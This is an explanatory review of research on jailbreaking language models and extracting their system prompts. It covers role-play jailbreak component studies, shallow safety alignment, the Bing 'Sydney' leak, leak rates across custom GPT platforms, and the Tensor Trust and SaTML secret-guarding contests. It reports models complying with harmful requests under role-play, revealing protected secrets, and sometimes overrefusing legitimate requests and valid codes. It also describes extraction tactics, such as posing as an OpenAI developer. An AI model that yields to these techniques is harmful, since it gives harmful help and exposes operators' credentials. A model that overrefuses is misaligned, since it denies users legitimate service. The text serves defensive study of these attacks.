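Wei and colleagues tested each popular role-play prompt as a single block of text. In August 2026, Chowdhury, Chang and Li's *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* divided such prompts into three parts: a persona, which gives the model an identity and an assignment; a scenario, which describes the situation around the request; and a closing instruction, which covers the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The harmful request was stated openly, in the same words throughout.

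Chowdhury and colleagues used a factorial design, testing every combination of a role-play prompt's three parts (the persona, the scenario and the closing instruction). Each part can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of a prompt. This lets a researcher measure what the persona adds to a plain request, and what it adds when the scenario or the closing instruction is already there. The team wrote four role-play prompts, combined them with 457 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and ran all eight versions on three small open models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

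When added alone to a plain request, the persona raised mean harmful compliance by 3.7 percentage points, the scenario by 5.4 and the closing instruction by 12.5. The last column below shows what the combinations would have produced if these effects simply added up.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | |
| Persona | 17.6% | |
| Scenario | 19.3% | |
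| Closing instruction | 26.4% | |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.0% |
| Persona and closing instruction | 50.9% | 30.1% |
| Scenario and closing instruction | 65.8% | 31.8% |
| All three | 80.2% | 35.5% |

The full prompt's effect was about 45 points larger than the sum of its parts' separate effects. No single figure can describe what a persona contributes, because its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. The persona added 3.7 points to a plain request, 31.2 points when the scenario was present, and 14.4 points when both other parts were present. A tester who tried each part alone would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

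A threshold might explain some of this. If each part weakens refusal a little, one part changes few answers, but several together could push many requests past the point where the model complies. Multiplying odds instead of adding percentages roughly allows for this. The persona multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.3, the scenario by 1.5 and the closing instruction by 2.2. Multiplying the initial odds by all three predicts a rate of 41%, still only half of the observed rate. Averaging over different models and requests makes this calculation imprecise, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the parts reinforce each other. That seems plausible, since rules for reporting on a situation mean little if the prompt doesn't describe one.

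The 13.9% baseline also averages over two collections with different compliance rates. On AdvBench, where the models refused almost every plain request, the full prompt raised average compliance across the three models from 2.0% to 89.4%. On HarmBench, where they already answered many plain requests, it raised the average from 25.9% to 71.0%. As with the DAN prompts on GPT-3.5, the role-play prompt raised compliance most where the safeguard had been working.

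Prompts that kept the models from refusing did not always produce harmful help. The models refused about 24% of requests whether the prompt combined a persona with a scenario or a scenario with a closing instruction, but harmful compliance was 15 percentage points higher with the second combination. The closing instruction seems to have kept the answers on the forbidden subject.

The study's main weakness is its labels. After the researchers added a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, they had 58,496 responses, of which 9,302 were marked uncertain in the archived judgments. With the labels unchanged, adding the scenario to the closing instruction raised compliance by 38.4 points. If every uncertain label is counted against the effect, the increase is still 9.9 points. The researchers also estimate that the scenario and closing instruction reinforce each other, adding 35 points beyond their separate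 effects, but counting the uncertain labels against this interaction could eliminate it. With a persona already present, the interaction estimate becomes negative, at about minus 9 points, perhaps because compliance was already high and had less room to rise. The evidence that combinations are powerful is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how their parts interact.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

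A role-play prompt might disguise a request so that the model no longer detects the harm, or the model might still detect it and answer anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues examined the models' internal activity to distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured how differently a model processed the two, both over the request itself and just before the answer began. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer on AdvBench, the difference kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% just before the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, 26% to 30% remained just before the answer. The researchers concluded that the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction had less influence where the answer began.

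Part of the pattern arises because these models process text from left to right, so an instruction placed after the request can't affect how the model processed the request. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not isolated a failure to pass information along. They found stronger evidence by reversing the internal changes caused by role-play, which brought refusals back, in some settings for every request tested. But a related intervention also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, so it is not yet a usable defence.

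It was already known that models represent harm and refusal separately. A fairly simple pattern of internal activity strongly influences whether a model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a second pattern in three open models that tracked whether a request was harmful. Strengthening this harm pattern made a model say that a harmless request could cause harm, while strengthening the refusal pattern generally did not change that judgement. *HARC* (2026), which describes a defence that links the two patterns, reports the same separation in five model families.

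Zhao and colleagues found that prompt templates and computed strings of characters weakened the pattern for refusal but often left the pattern for harm in place. Persuasive rewordings could change the model's judgement of harm as well. So the popular idea that a jailbreak fools a chatbot into thinking a request is innocent fits persuasion better than role-play.

Models may not always recognise the harm in a role-play prompt. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm pattern and tested it on template jailbreaks that had worked. It caught all of them on Llama 2 and Llama 3 but only 53.5% on Qwen2, where the harm pattern in the rest was too weak to trigger the detector. Llama Guard 3, a conventional classifier, caught 91.4% of the successful templates on Qwen2. On persuasive prompts, the detector caught 41.6% to 75.0%, depending on the model, while Llama Guard caught at most 17.8%.

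### Roles that nobody wrote as jailbreaks

Many people give a chatbot a role for ordinary reasons, such as practising a language or getting help with homework. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such roles affect a model's resistance to attack. They prepared jailbreaks against models in their default setting, then reused the same attacks with only the system prompt changed.

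One experiment tested 15 role prompts from a public, user-contributed collection. With no role, the attack succeeded 14% of the time. The role of a philosophy tutor, which encouraged open discussion of ethics, raised the success rate to 64%. The role of a performance engineer, who makes computer code run faster, lowered it to 4%. If this experiment used 50 requests, like the paper's main tests, the drop amounts to only five requests and could be partly due to chance, whereas the increase is much too large for chance to explain.

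In the paper's larger experiment, which used five personality descriptions instead of jobs, harmful requests never succeeded in any setting without a separate attack, but the personalities changed how well those attacks worked. Park and colleagues tested three automated attacks on seven small open models, and in 18 of the 21 pairings at least one personality made the attack more successful. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%. A different attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under the most protective personality.

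No role was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious personality caused that 56-point rise on Llama 2 7B, but on the same model it added only 4 points to a second attack and nothing to a third.

The success rate depended on the wording of a personality description as well as its meaning. On Llama 2 13B, the original description of an agreeable personality lowered the rate from the default 14% to 6%, while ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. Park and colleagues stress that the five personalities kept the same ranking after paraphrasing, which is true of the averages. Still, a developer who had tested only the original description would have thought that agreeableness protected the model.

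An attack's success rate against a model in its default setting may therefore be a poor predictor of its success against the same model inside an application. One attack had nearly identical default success rates against Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, 88% and 90%. Across the five personalities, its success rate ranged from 72% to 84% against Llama 3 8B and from 38% to 86% against Llama 3.1 8B.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

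Chowdhury and colleagues located the change just before the answer begins, and independent evidence indicates that safety training has much of its effect there. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from. They gave both the text of harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

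The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Training can bring the rate of harmful answers close to zero just by making the model less likely to begin one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model begins a harmful answer once in a thousand times and, having begun, continues 95% of the time. Its rate of harmful answers is about 0.1%, so it looks very safe. If a prompt makes the harmful opening certain, the rate rises to 95%, even though the model's tendency to continue has not changed.

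Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests to test how the start of an answer affects the rest of it. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They then started the safety-trained version's answer with part of a harmful one. The model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0% when given forty.

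They attribute this to the training examples. People who write example answers refuse at the beginning, and nobody naturally starts to explain a crime and then refuses midway. When a model learns from feedback on its own answers, it soon refuses almost every harmful request at the start, so it gets hardly any practice at stopping later.

To give the model that practice, Qi and colleagues trained it further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its general ability. The attack success rate when the answer already began with forty harmful tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The rate for attacks that append a computed string fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same kind of requests. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped by about two points.

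None of these attacks was a role-play prompt, so the link to DAN is indirect. It rests partly on Wei and colleagues' observation that DAN dictates how an answer starts. In the component study, the closing instruction, which includes directions for the form of the answer, also had the largest effect of any single part. But the persona and scenario together produced 50.5% compliance without it, so role-play can evidently change how a model begins its answer without dictating the opening.

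*ShallowDefend*, an October 2026 paper on a defence, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. But it cites Qi and colleagues for this claim, so it isn't separate evidence that the newest commercial models have the same weakness.

### Which explanation fits role-play

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can both explain why jailbreaks work, and a single prompt can exploit both. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. A prompt's success should depend on what it demands of the model if objectives compete, and on how much it differs from the safety training examples if that training has gaps.

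The reversed rules in Wei and colleagues' experiment support the competition explanation, at least for that technique. A list of rules forbidding apologies worked on a quarter of the requests, while a list encouraging them, which is about as unusual, never worked. Base64 supports the other explanation, because the encoding puts no pressure on the model to comply and became dangerous only when a model could read it.

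The evidence is mixed on whether role-play prompts work because of gaps in safety training. Claude v1.3 resisted most of these prompts after apparently being trained on them, which supports that explanation. So do the experiments on GPT-3.5, in which small rewordings made blocked prompts work again. But Claude also refused harmless questions in the same prompts, which suggests that it had learned to avoid a certain kind of role-play, an easier task than deciding when to break character.

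A 2023 result shows how hard it is to distinguish competition between a model's goals from a gap in its safety training. Wei and colleagues found that a popular role-play prompt never worked on GPT-4 as a user's message, but the same text worked on 53% of requests when they placed it in the system prompt. GPT-4 may have given more weight to instructions in the system prompt, so that following them competed with safety. Or OpenAI may have trained the model against such prompts only in users' messages, which would be a gap in the training.

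The component study doesn't settle the matter either, because both explanations predict that combinations work better. A complete role-play makes a stronger demand than a persona alone, and it is probably further from the safety examples too. The measurements of internal activity count against one version of mismatched generalization, in which the model fails to recognize that a request inside a role-play is harmful. It is still possible that the model recognizes the harm but has learned to refuse only in familiar settings, which is another version of the same explanation.

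Competition alone does not easily explain Park and colleagues' results. The philosophy tutor role includes no instruction to help with crimes and no rule against refusing. The researchers suggest that safety training may not carry over evenly from the default setting to others, which is close to mismatched generalization. The tutor's instruction to discuss ethics openly might still weaken refusal slightly, but that would hardly explain why the same personality has a large effect under one attack and none under another.

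A more direct test of competition would change what the training rewards and see whether jailbreaks work better. In a similar test, *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) further trained small open models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics, using six training objectives, and then attacked them with five kinds of jailbreak, including DAN and role-play. After a little training, the choice of objective made almost no difference. After more training, models that had learned simply to reproduce the example answers became more vulnerable to DAN, while an objective that also contrasted safe with unsafe answers kept the jailbreak success rate low.

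Competing objectives would predict this, but the support is weak. Two of the six methods learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers that the others did not have, so the methods differed in more than their objectives. The averages also fit the prediction less neatly. Across all attacks and amounts of mathematics training, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against models trained by simple imitation, and 11.5% of the time against models trained with a method that limits how far the model may drift, which the paper describes as protective.

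Shallow training is compatible with both other explanations, because it concerns where in the answer the refusal happens, while they concern why it fails. If refusal depends mostly on the opening, a competing instruction has to override the safety training only for the first few tokens, and a gap in the training has to affect only those tokens. Recovery examples would be a good way to test this account on role-play, because they train the model to stop after the character has begun to speak. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that such examples could help, but they did not try them on role-play prompts.

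Researchers have not settled on an explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Wei and colleagues' two factors a prominent hypothesis, but says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not sufficiently understood.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can inspect and alter their internal activity. Companies do not give outsiders that access to their leading models. Of the experiments described here, only those of Wei and colleagues used leading commercial systems, all from 2023. The researchers could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the details of how they trained their models.

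If three small models refuse nearly all plain AdvBench requests but answer most of them inside a role-play, then a model that refuses plain requests won't necessarily refuse the same requests in a story. Tests on small models are enough to show that this mechanism exists. However, the 80.2% figure depends on the models, the four prompts and the requests used, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for a commercial chatbot.

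Results from small models could overstate or understate how vulnerable a leading model is to jailbreaks. A leading model has usually had more extensive safety training, and its operator may also run classifiers. But a more capable model can follow complicated prompts that confuse a small one, as GPT-4 did with prompts encoded in Base64.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them detect a harmful request inside a fictional scene. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without such reasoning. Turning reasoning on reduced harmful compliance under role-play from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench and from 88.9% to 88.6% on HarmBench. Reasoning gave this model little protection, though a larger model with safety training for its reasoning might do better.

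The eight-version test itself needs no access to a model's internals, so a developer could run it on a commercial chatbot through the chat interface and repeat it under the roles that customers assign.

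## Bing Chat's leaked instructions and what later leaks revealed

Developers usually define a chatbot's role in a system prompt that users can't see. Microsoft presented Bing Chat, its AI search assistant, on Tuesday 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. The next day, Stanford University student Kevin Liu used a prompt injection to get the chatbot to print its system prompt, the instructions that preceded every conversation, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

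### Sydney's rules

The instructions gave the chatbot the codename Sydney but required it to introduce itself as Bing, avoid answers that violated the copyright of books or song lyrics, and politely decline to tell jokes that could hurt a group of people. An excerpt that Willison (2023) posted the next day also bans it from writing jokes, poems, stories, tweets or code for influential politicians, activists and heads of state.

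Some of the rules concerned secrecy. Sydney was not to disclose its codename. If a user asked for the rules or tried to change them, it was to refuse because they were "confidential and permanent". The rule against disclosing the codename had to state it, so anyone who obtained the rules also learned the codename.

At first nobody outside Microsoft could be sure the text was real, because a language model can invent plausible instructions. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that it might all be hallucinated or out of date. On Thursday another university student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the list differently, by posing as a developer at OpenAI, which supplied the model behind Bing Chat. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* reported that other users told the chatbot it was in a special mode, as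 some ChatGPT jailbreaks did. If the model had been inventing the rules, different methods would probably have produced different lists. On 14 February Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

People can draw wrong conclusions even from a genuine leak. According to the leaked text, Sydney's built-in knowledge ended in 2021, and The Decoder took this to mean that the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5. Microsoft later disclosed that it ran on GPT-4.

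By Friday Kevin Liu's original prompt had stopped working. He told Ars Technica he doubted Microsoft had done more than adjust a content filter, and then he got the instructions again by another method. Roulston called the rules "part of an evolving list of controls", although the leaked text described them as permanent. According to the technology site BGR, she also said Sydney was the internal codename of an earlier chat project.

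Two months later, Microsoft described the instructions openly in *The new Bing* (2023). The document calls them the metaprompt and explains that the model receives them together with the user's message, the recent conversation and the top search results. The metaprompt was only one of the safeguards. Classifiers checked search queries, chat messages and generated answers for harmful content. When they flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search. Someone who had read the metaprompt knew the model's rules but still had to get past the classifiers. Users also had to sign in, which helped Microsoft act against people who broke its code of conduct. Microsoft limited the length of chats as well, but said it did so because long sessions tended to produce repetitive answers or the wrong tone.

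In May 2023 von Hagen obtained the system prompt of GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, again by posing as an OpenAI developer. The prompt included a rule against disclosing its rules. In *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, Willison (2023) advised developers to stop trying to prevent such leaks, arguing that the attempt only made things embarrassing when the prompt inevitably came out.

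### How often deployed applications leak

Bing Chat and Copilot Chat came from a large company, but people can now build a chatbot without writing code. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can customize with instructions and files. The same month, *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that a series of prompts had exposed the instructions and uploaded files of most of the custom GPTs tested.

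*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) later reported that 92.2% of custom GPTs leak their instructions. Other researchers, including Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), quote this as a result for 14,904 custom GPTs, but the counts in the 2025 paper cover far fewer.

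Ogundoyin and colleagues drew a random sample from a list of 349,000 custom GPTs. They sorted the 14,904 sampled GPTs that were still available into nine categories, but considered only 200 applications each from "Other" and uncategorized, which together must contain more than 10,000. The results add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 applications, or 92.9%. The body of the paper gives the same percentage, so the 92.2% in the abstract is probably a mistake. The smaller total hardly affects the conclusion, because these two categories leaked about as often as the rest.

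The researchers sent each application one prepared prompt for each type of attack and marked the response as vulnerable or not. In their methods section, they don't mention checking the leaked text against the developer's real instructions, so some of the leaks may be partial or invented.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They took their extraction prompts from public security collections and sent each prompt ten times.

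Where they could, the researchers asked the developer whether the output was the real system prompt. Otherwise, at least seven of the ten replies to the same prompt had to contain consistent text, and two researchers then had to confirm the leak independently.

By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms, but the paper does not list the rates by platform name. The seven-in-ten rule is stricter than the usual practice of counting a jailbreak as successful if any one of many tries works. It can't completely rule out invented text, since a model might produce much the same invention every time. The published total also combines leaks that developers confirmed with those that only the researchers confirmed. The two studies used different applications, prompts and criteria, so the slightly lower rate than in 2025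 is not evidence of progress.

### Why a rule against leaking rarely holds

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had a rule like Copilot Chat's against disclosing the model's instructions. Nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that kept their prompts hidden also had one, so the rules may have prevented some leaks. But even if all 136 did, about 80% of the applications with such a rule (553 of 689) still leaked.

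Ogundoyin and colleagues are more hopeful about protective instructions. They took the few custom GPTs that had resisted all seven of their attacks, and those that had failed all seven, and asked each which OpenAI model it ran on. Those that answered named the same two models, so the researchers concluded that the resistant GPTs were stronger because their creators had added extra protection. That is possible, but 11 of the 21 resistant GPTs refused to answer, and chatbots aren't very reliable at identifying their own model.

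Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of the leaks in attention, the calculation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. They combined 10 system prompts with 100 different rules against leaking and 200 extraction prompts, which gave 200,000 tests on each of three small open models. For each test they calculated what they call the defense attention ratio:

DAR = *A*def / (*A*def + *A*adv).

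Here *A*def is the average attention from the answer's tokens to the rule against leaking, and *A*adv is their average attention to the attacker's text. The ratio is 0.5 when the two are equal. It tended to be lower when an extraction succeeded than when it failed, and the difference was already visible at the first token of the answer. This fits the evidence that a model's safety training has much of its effect in the first few tokens.

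The researchers attribute the imbalance to how a model calculates attention. The model scores each earlier token on how well it matches what the model is currently producing. The attacker's text scores slightly higher on average because the model is producing a reply to it. The model then converts the scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. A small difference in scores can therefore become a large difference in weights.

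A low ratio might also be a symptom, if a model that is about to comply attends less to the rule for some other reason. The researchers built a defence called AREA, which adds a short trained sequence after the rule against leaking to draw the model's attention back to it. Leaks became much less severe. But they also trained the sequence to make the model refuse extraction attempts, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attention.

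### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues also sorted the 1,064 leaked prompts by what they contain. One prompt can appear in several rows of the table, and the numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tools and their inputs | 5.1% | 54 |
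| Content from the application's private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Defence rules for the underlying model | 0.8% | 9 |

Functional logic is the description of the application's task and the rules it follows. It is often most of what the developer created, and a competitor who has it can build a copy. The personal data included names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. The access secrets included API keys, the passwords that one program uses to identify itself to another.

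The defence rules in the last row are more specific than a general order to keep the prompt secret. They describe how the underlying model should recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections and when it should refuse. Most of these cases came from a single platform.

### From a leaked rule to a successful attack

One argument for keeping system prompts secret is that attackers who have read them succeed more often than attackers who have to guess. A system prompt states what the chatbot refuses and under what conditions, so an attacker who reads a leaked one can look for requests that the rules don't cover, or for wording that seems to satisfy the conditions.

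OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt sets out limits of $5,000 a day for a customer's transactions and $10,000 for a customer's loans. It warns that an attacker who learns these figures could get around the controls, for instance by making transactions above the limit. Whether an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it depends on where the bank enforces it.

If the bank's payment software checks every transaction, a transfer of $6,000 fails even if the chatbot agreed to it. The attacker has learned only what the bank probably tells its customers anyway. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, the attacker just has to persuade the chatbot to ignore it. Knowing the prompt's exact wording might help, but the attack could work without it. OWASP draws the same distinction in its general advice, which says the fundamental risk is leaving authorization checks to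 a language model, not the disclosure of the prompt.

The attacker may not need a leak to learn the figure either. Suppose the limit is a multiple of $100 and no more than $12,800, and the chatbot truthfully tells customers whether it could transfer a given sum. The attacker can then find the limit in seven questions by halving the remaining range each time. A leak is more useful for learning rules that rarely apply, or when the operator might notice this kind of probing.

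The measurements support the first part of the argument. Most of the tested applications leaked, and the leaked prompts always contained operating rules. In some cases, a leak could also have helped an attacker do something worse. Yang and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability in Windsurf, an AI coding tool, that let an attacker use details from the leaked prompt to misuse its web page reader and obtain sensitive configuration files. But the web page reader was insufficiently protected, and keeping the prompt secret would not have fixed that.

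There is little evidence that attacks succeed more often once the attacker has read the system prompt. A proper test would give two groups of attackers the same application, the same forbidden requests and the same number of tries, but show the system prompt to only one group. Neither of the large leak studies did this. Ogundoyin and colleagues tried jailbreaks on the same custom GPTs that had leaked their instructions, but they used the same fixed prompts on all of them instead of drawing on the leaked text. Yang and colleagues scored leaks by how closely the output resembled the original prompt, and they left it to future work to find out how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker. OWASP's example of an attacker who extracts a prompt and then bypasses its rules is hypothetical.

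One experiment by Yang and colleagues comes somewhat close to such a test. A language model repeatedly rewrote extraction prompts to get past AREA, guided only by the chatbot's replies, and made slow progress. The researchers then selected among the same attempts by comparing the replies with the real system prompt, which a normal attacker could not do. With this selection, the defence clearly weakened, and after 90 rounds the replies were fairly close in meaning to the hidden text, though mostly paraphrased. Information about the prompt evidently helped to choose better attacks. But these attacks aimed to extract the prompt, which an attacker who already has it doesn't need to do. It remains open whether the same information would help someone break the chatbot's other rules.

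A leaked system prompt could plausibly make attacks more likely to succeed. Park and colleagues found that changing the role in the system prompt could change an attack's success rate by more than 50 percentage points. An attacker with the real prompt and access to the same model can therefore build a copy of the application and practise on it without appearing in the operator's logs. Practice with a guessed prompt would be less realistic. How much this raises the success rate against a real application would have to be measured, and I would not expect the same result for a chatbot with classifiers as for one that relies on its prompt alone.

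### The case for openness

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers apply the same principle to other safeguards, which should work even when attackers know their design. A written rule that works only while it stays secret does not meet this standard.

Kerckhoffs's principle describes what a good safeguard should withstand, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a weak one. A developer might still hide a prompt to slow attackers down. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time it gains and what drawbacks it has. Bing Chat's instructions stayed hidden for a day. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, public collections now contain the system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit.

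Defences that hide a prompt more effectively can make the chatbot less useful. Yang and colleagues compared seven existing defences on small open models, using a language model to score both the leaks and the usefulness of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of defence | Leak score (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four defences that add text to the prompt | 5.6 to 7.1 | 7.1 to 7.6 |
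| PromptKeeper, which checks the output for leaks | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with learned numbers | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec, which moves the prompt into the model's internal activity | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The two defences that nearly stopped the leaks also removed the readable prompt, losing some of the detail the chatbot needed to do its work. The researchers report that their own defence, AREA, protects about as well while keeping the prompt in place, and improves average usability by more than 33% over the other two. AREA requires separate training for each system prompt.

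Some companies have decided not to bother keeping their system prompts secret. In a post about the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that techniques for making Claude reveal its system prompt are not cybersecurity risks. The company does not intend to prevent them, and it publishes the prompts itself. Anthropic can do this more easily than many developers because it also relies on classifiers, access controls, safety training and monitoring, which still work after someone reads the prompt. The statement also seems to be about Anthropic's own prompts, so it doesn't follow that a bank or a shop can safely disclose the instructions it has written for a chatbot built on Claude.

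xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had a different reason. It began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorized change to the prompt had made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said that the public would be able to review its changes to the prompt. Publication of this kind lets outsiders see which instructions a chatbot has received, though they have to trust the company that the published version is the one in use.

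A small developer's strongest reason for secrecy may be commercial. Someone who has spent weeks writing instructions for a custom GPT has little else to protect, and others can copy the product as soon as the instructions leak. Willison's advice doesn't prevent that loss, but the leak rates suggest that a product whose whole value lies in its system prompt is easy to copy, even if the prompt includes a rule against leaking.

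### What can be public and what must stay out

The bookshop in the opening example could publish its rule against revealing endings, but not its voucher code. Credentials like that code correspond to the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, the only part of a system that has to stay secret.

Yang and colleagues found a popular travel-planning application whose developer had put an API key for Amap, a Chinese map service, into the system prompt so that the chatbot could plan routes. Anyone who extracts the prompt can use the map service with the developer's key. Telling the chatbot to protect the key would be a poor remedy, because in a test by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, 296 of 363 models revealed a secret that their system prompt ordered them to protect.

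The chatbot doesn't need to see the key. It can send the application's server a request for a route between two places, and the server adds the key, contacts the map service and returns only the route. Since the key never enters the model's input, no prompt can make the model print it. If a key has already been in a system prompt, the developer should replace it as well as delete it from the prompt, because someone may already have a copy.

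OWASP recommends keeping other sensitive details out of the prompt, including database names, user roles and permission structures. These details can help an attacker choose a target even though they aren't credentials. For example, an attacker who knows what type of database an application uses can prepare commands for that type. When an AI system's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP advises developers to use several agents and give each one only the access its task requires. That way, an attacker who takes control of one agent can't use the permissions of the others.

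A chatbot rarely needs personal data such as its developer's home address, so this is easier to protect than private documents, whose content an application may need to answer questions. If a user should never see a document, the application has to withhold it from the model during that user's conversation, because instructing the model to keep it confidential is not enough.

The six companies that run the platforms all acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but they disagree about how serious these leaks are. Alibaba and Baidu classified them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards, while the other four assigned no rating. Alibaba and Baidu's rating is compatible with Anthropic's assessment, because the two companies host applications by many outside developers, some of whom put keys in their prompts.

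## Contests to guard a secret with written instructions

Putting a secret code in a system prompt is a good way to test a prompt-based defence, a safeguard that consists only of instructions added to the model's input, although it is a bad way to build an application. The experimenter puts a made-up code in the system prompt, a defender writes instructions telling the model to keep it secret, and an attacker tries to get it using only the chat. A program can check the result by comparing two strings, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful or useful enough to count. Many published success rates for jailbreak prompts are wrong because of errors in that judgement.

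The test must also require the defended chatbot to keep doing its ordinary job, because otherwise a model that refused everything would never lose.

### The Tensor Trust game

In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) turned this test into an online game about a bank. Each player protected an account with an access code and two blocks of instructions, one placed before whatever a visitor typed and one after it. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was supposed to say "access granted" only to a visitor who typed the code. An attacker who got the model to say those words stole part of the defender's balance, and a failed attack earned the defender a little money. The game accepted a defence only if the real code opened the account.

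The first dataset contained 126,808 attacks, about 70,000 of them distinct, and 46,457 defences. In the 2024 conference version, Toyer and colleagues counted more than 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences.

Players broke into accounts in two ways. Some extracted the code, which many defenders had written into their instructions, and typed it in. Others got the model to disregard the rule requiring the code and say "access granted" without it, which could work even if the code stayed secret.

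The better defences were mostly plain prose. They stated the code and the reply to give anyone who didn't enter it, told the model that it was a security system, marked the visitor's text as untrusted, or repeated the instructions several times. Attacks became more elaborate because players who had been robbed reused parts of the successful attack against others.

Toyer and colleagues also replayed selected attacks against other models. GPT-4 resisted them much better than the rest and still accepted valid codes. The smallest Llama 2 model resisted takeovers partly because it refused the defenders' instructions too, and Claude 2 often rejected the real code as if it were an attack. Llama 2 models sometimes leaked parts of the prompt while politely explaining why they couldn't help. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting the defender's instructions in system messages instead of user messages gave little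 extra protection.

### The SaTML contest

Defenders had more tools in the contest that Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. SaTML is an academic conference on secure machine learning. Besides writing a system prompt, each defending team could add a Python filter and a second language model that edited the chatbot's replies. The secret was a six-character string, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

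The contest had 163 registered teams, of which 39 submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 after checking that the chatbots still handled unrelated requests. Attackers could then practise without limit on copies that held other secrets. In the scored phase, the secret was fixed, and teams lost points for every extra chat and had ten guesses per defence.

Attackers broke all 44 defences. They made many attempts on each one, so they often succeeded eventually even though only 5,461 of the 137,063 recorded chats (4%) ended with the right secret. The chats cover 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, and in 610 of these pairings (51%) the team got the secret at least once.

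Attackers succeeded more often in longer conversations. Based on the published shares, they succeeded in about 3% of chats in which they sent a single message and about 11% of those in which they sent four to seven. Some of this difference may be due to attackers continuing when they were already making progress.

The defence prizes went to the three teams whose defences were broken by the fewest attackers. All three put decoys, fake secrets for the model to give away, in the system prompt and used a code filter that removed the real secret and simple variants of it. Two of the teams also won prizes for attack.

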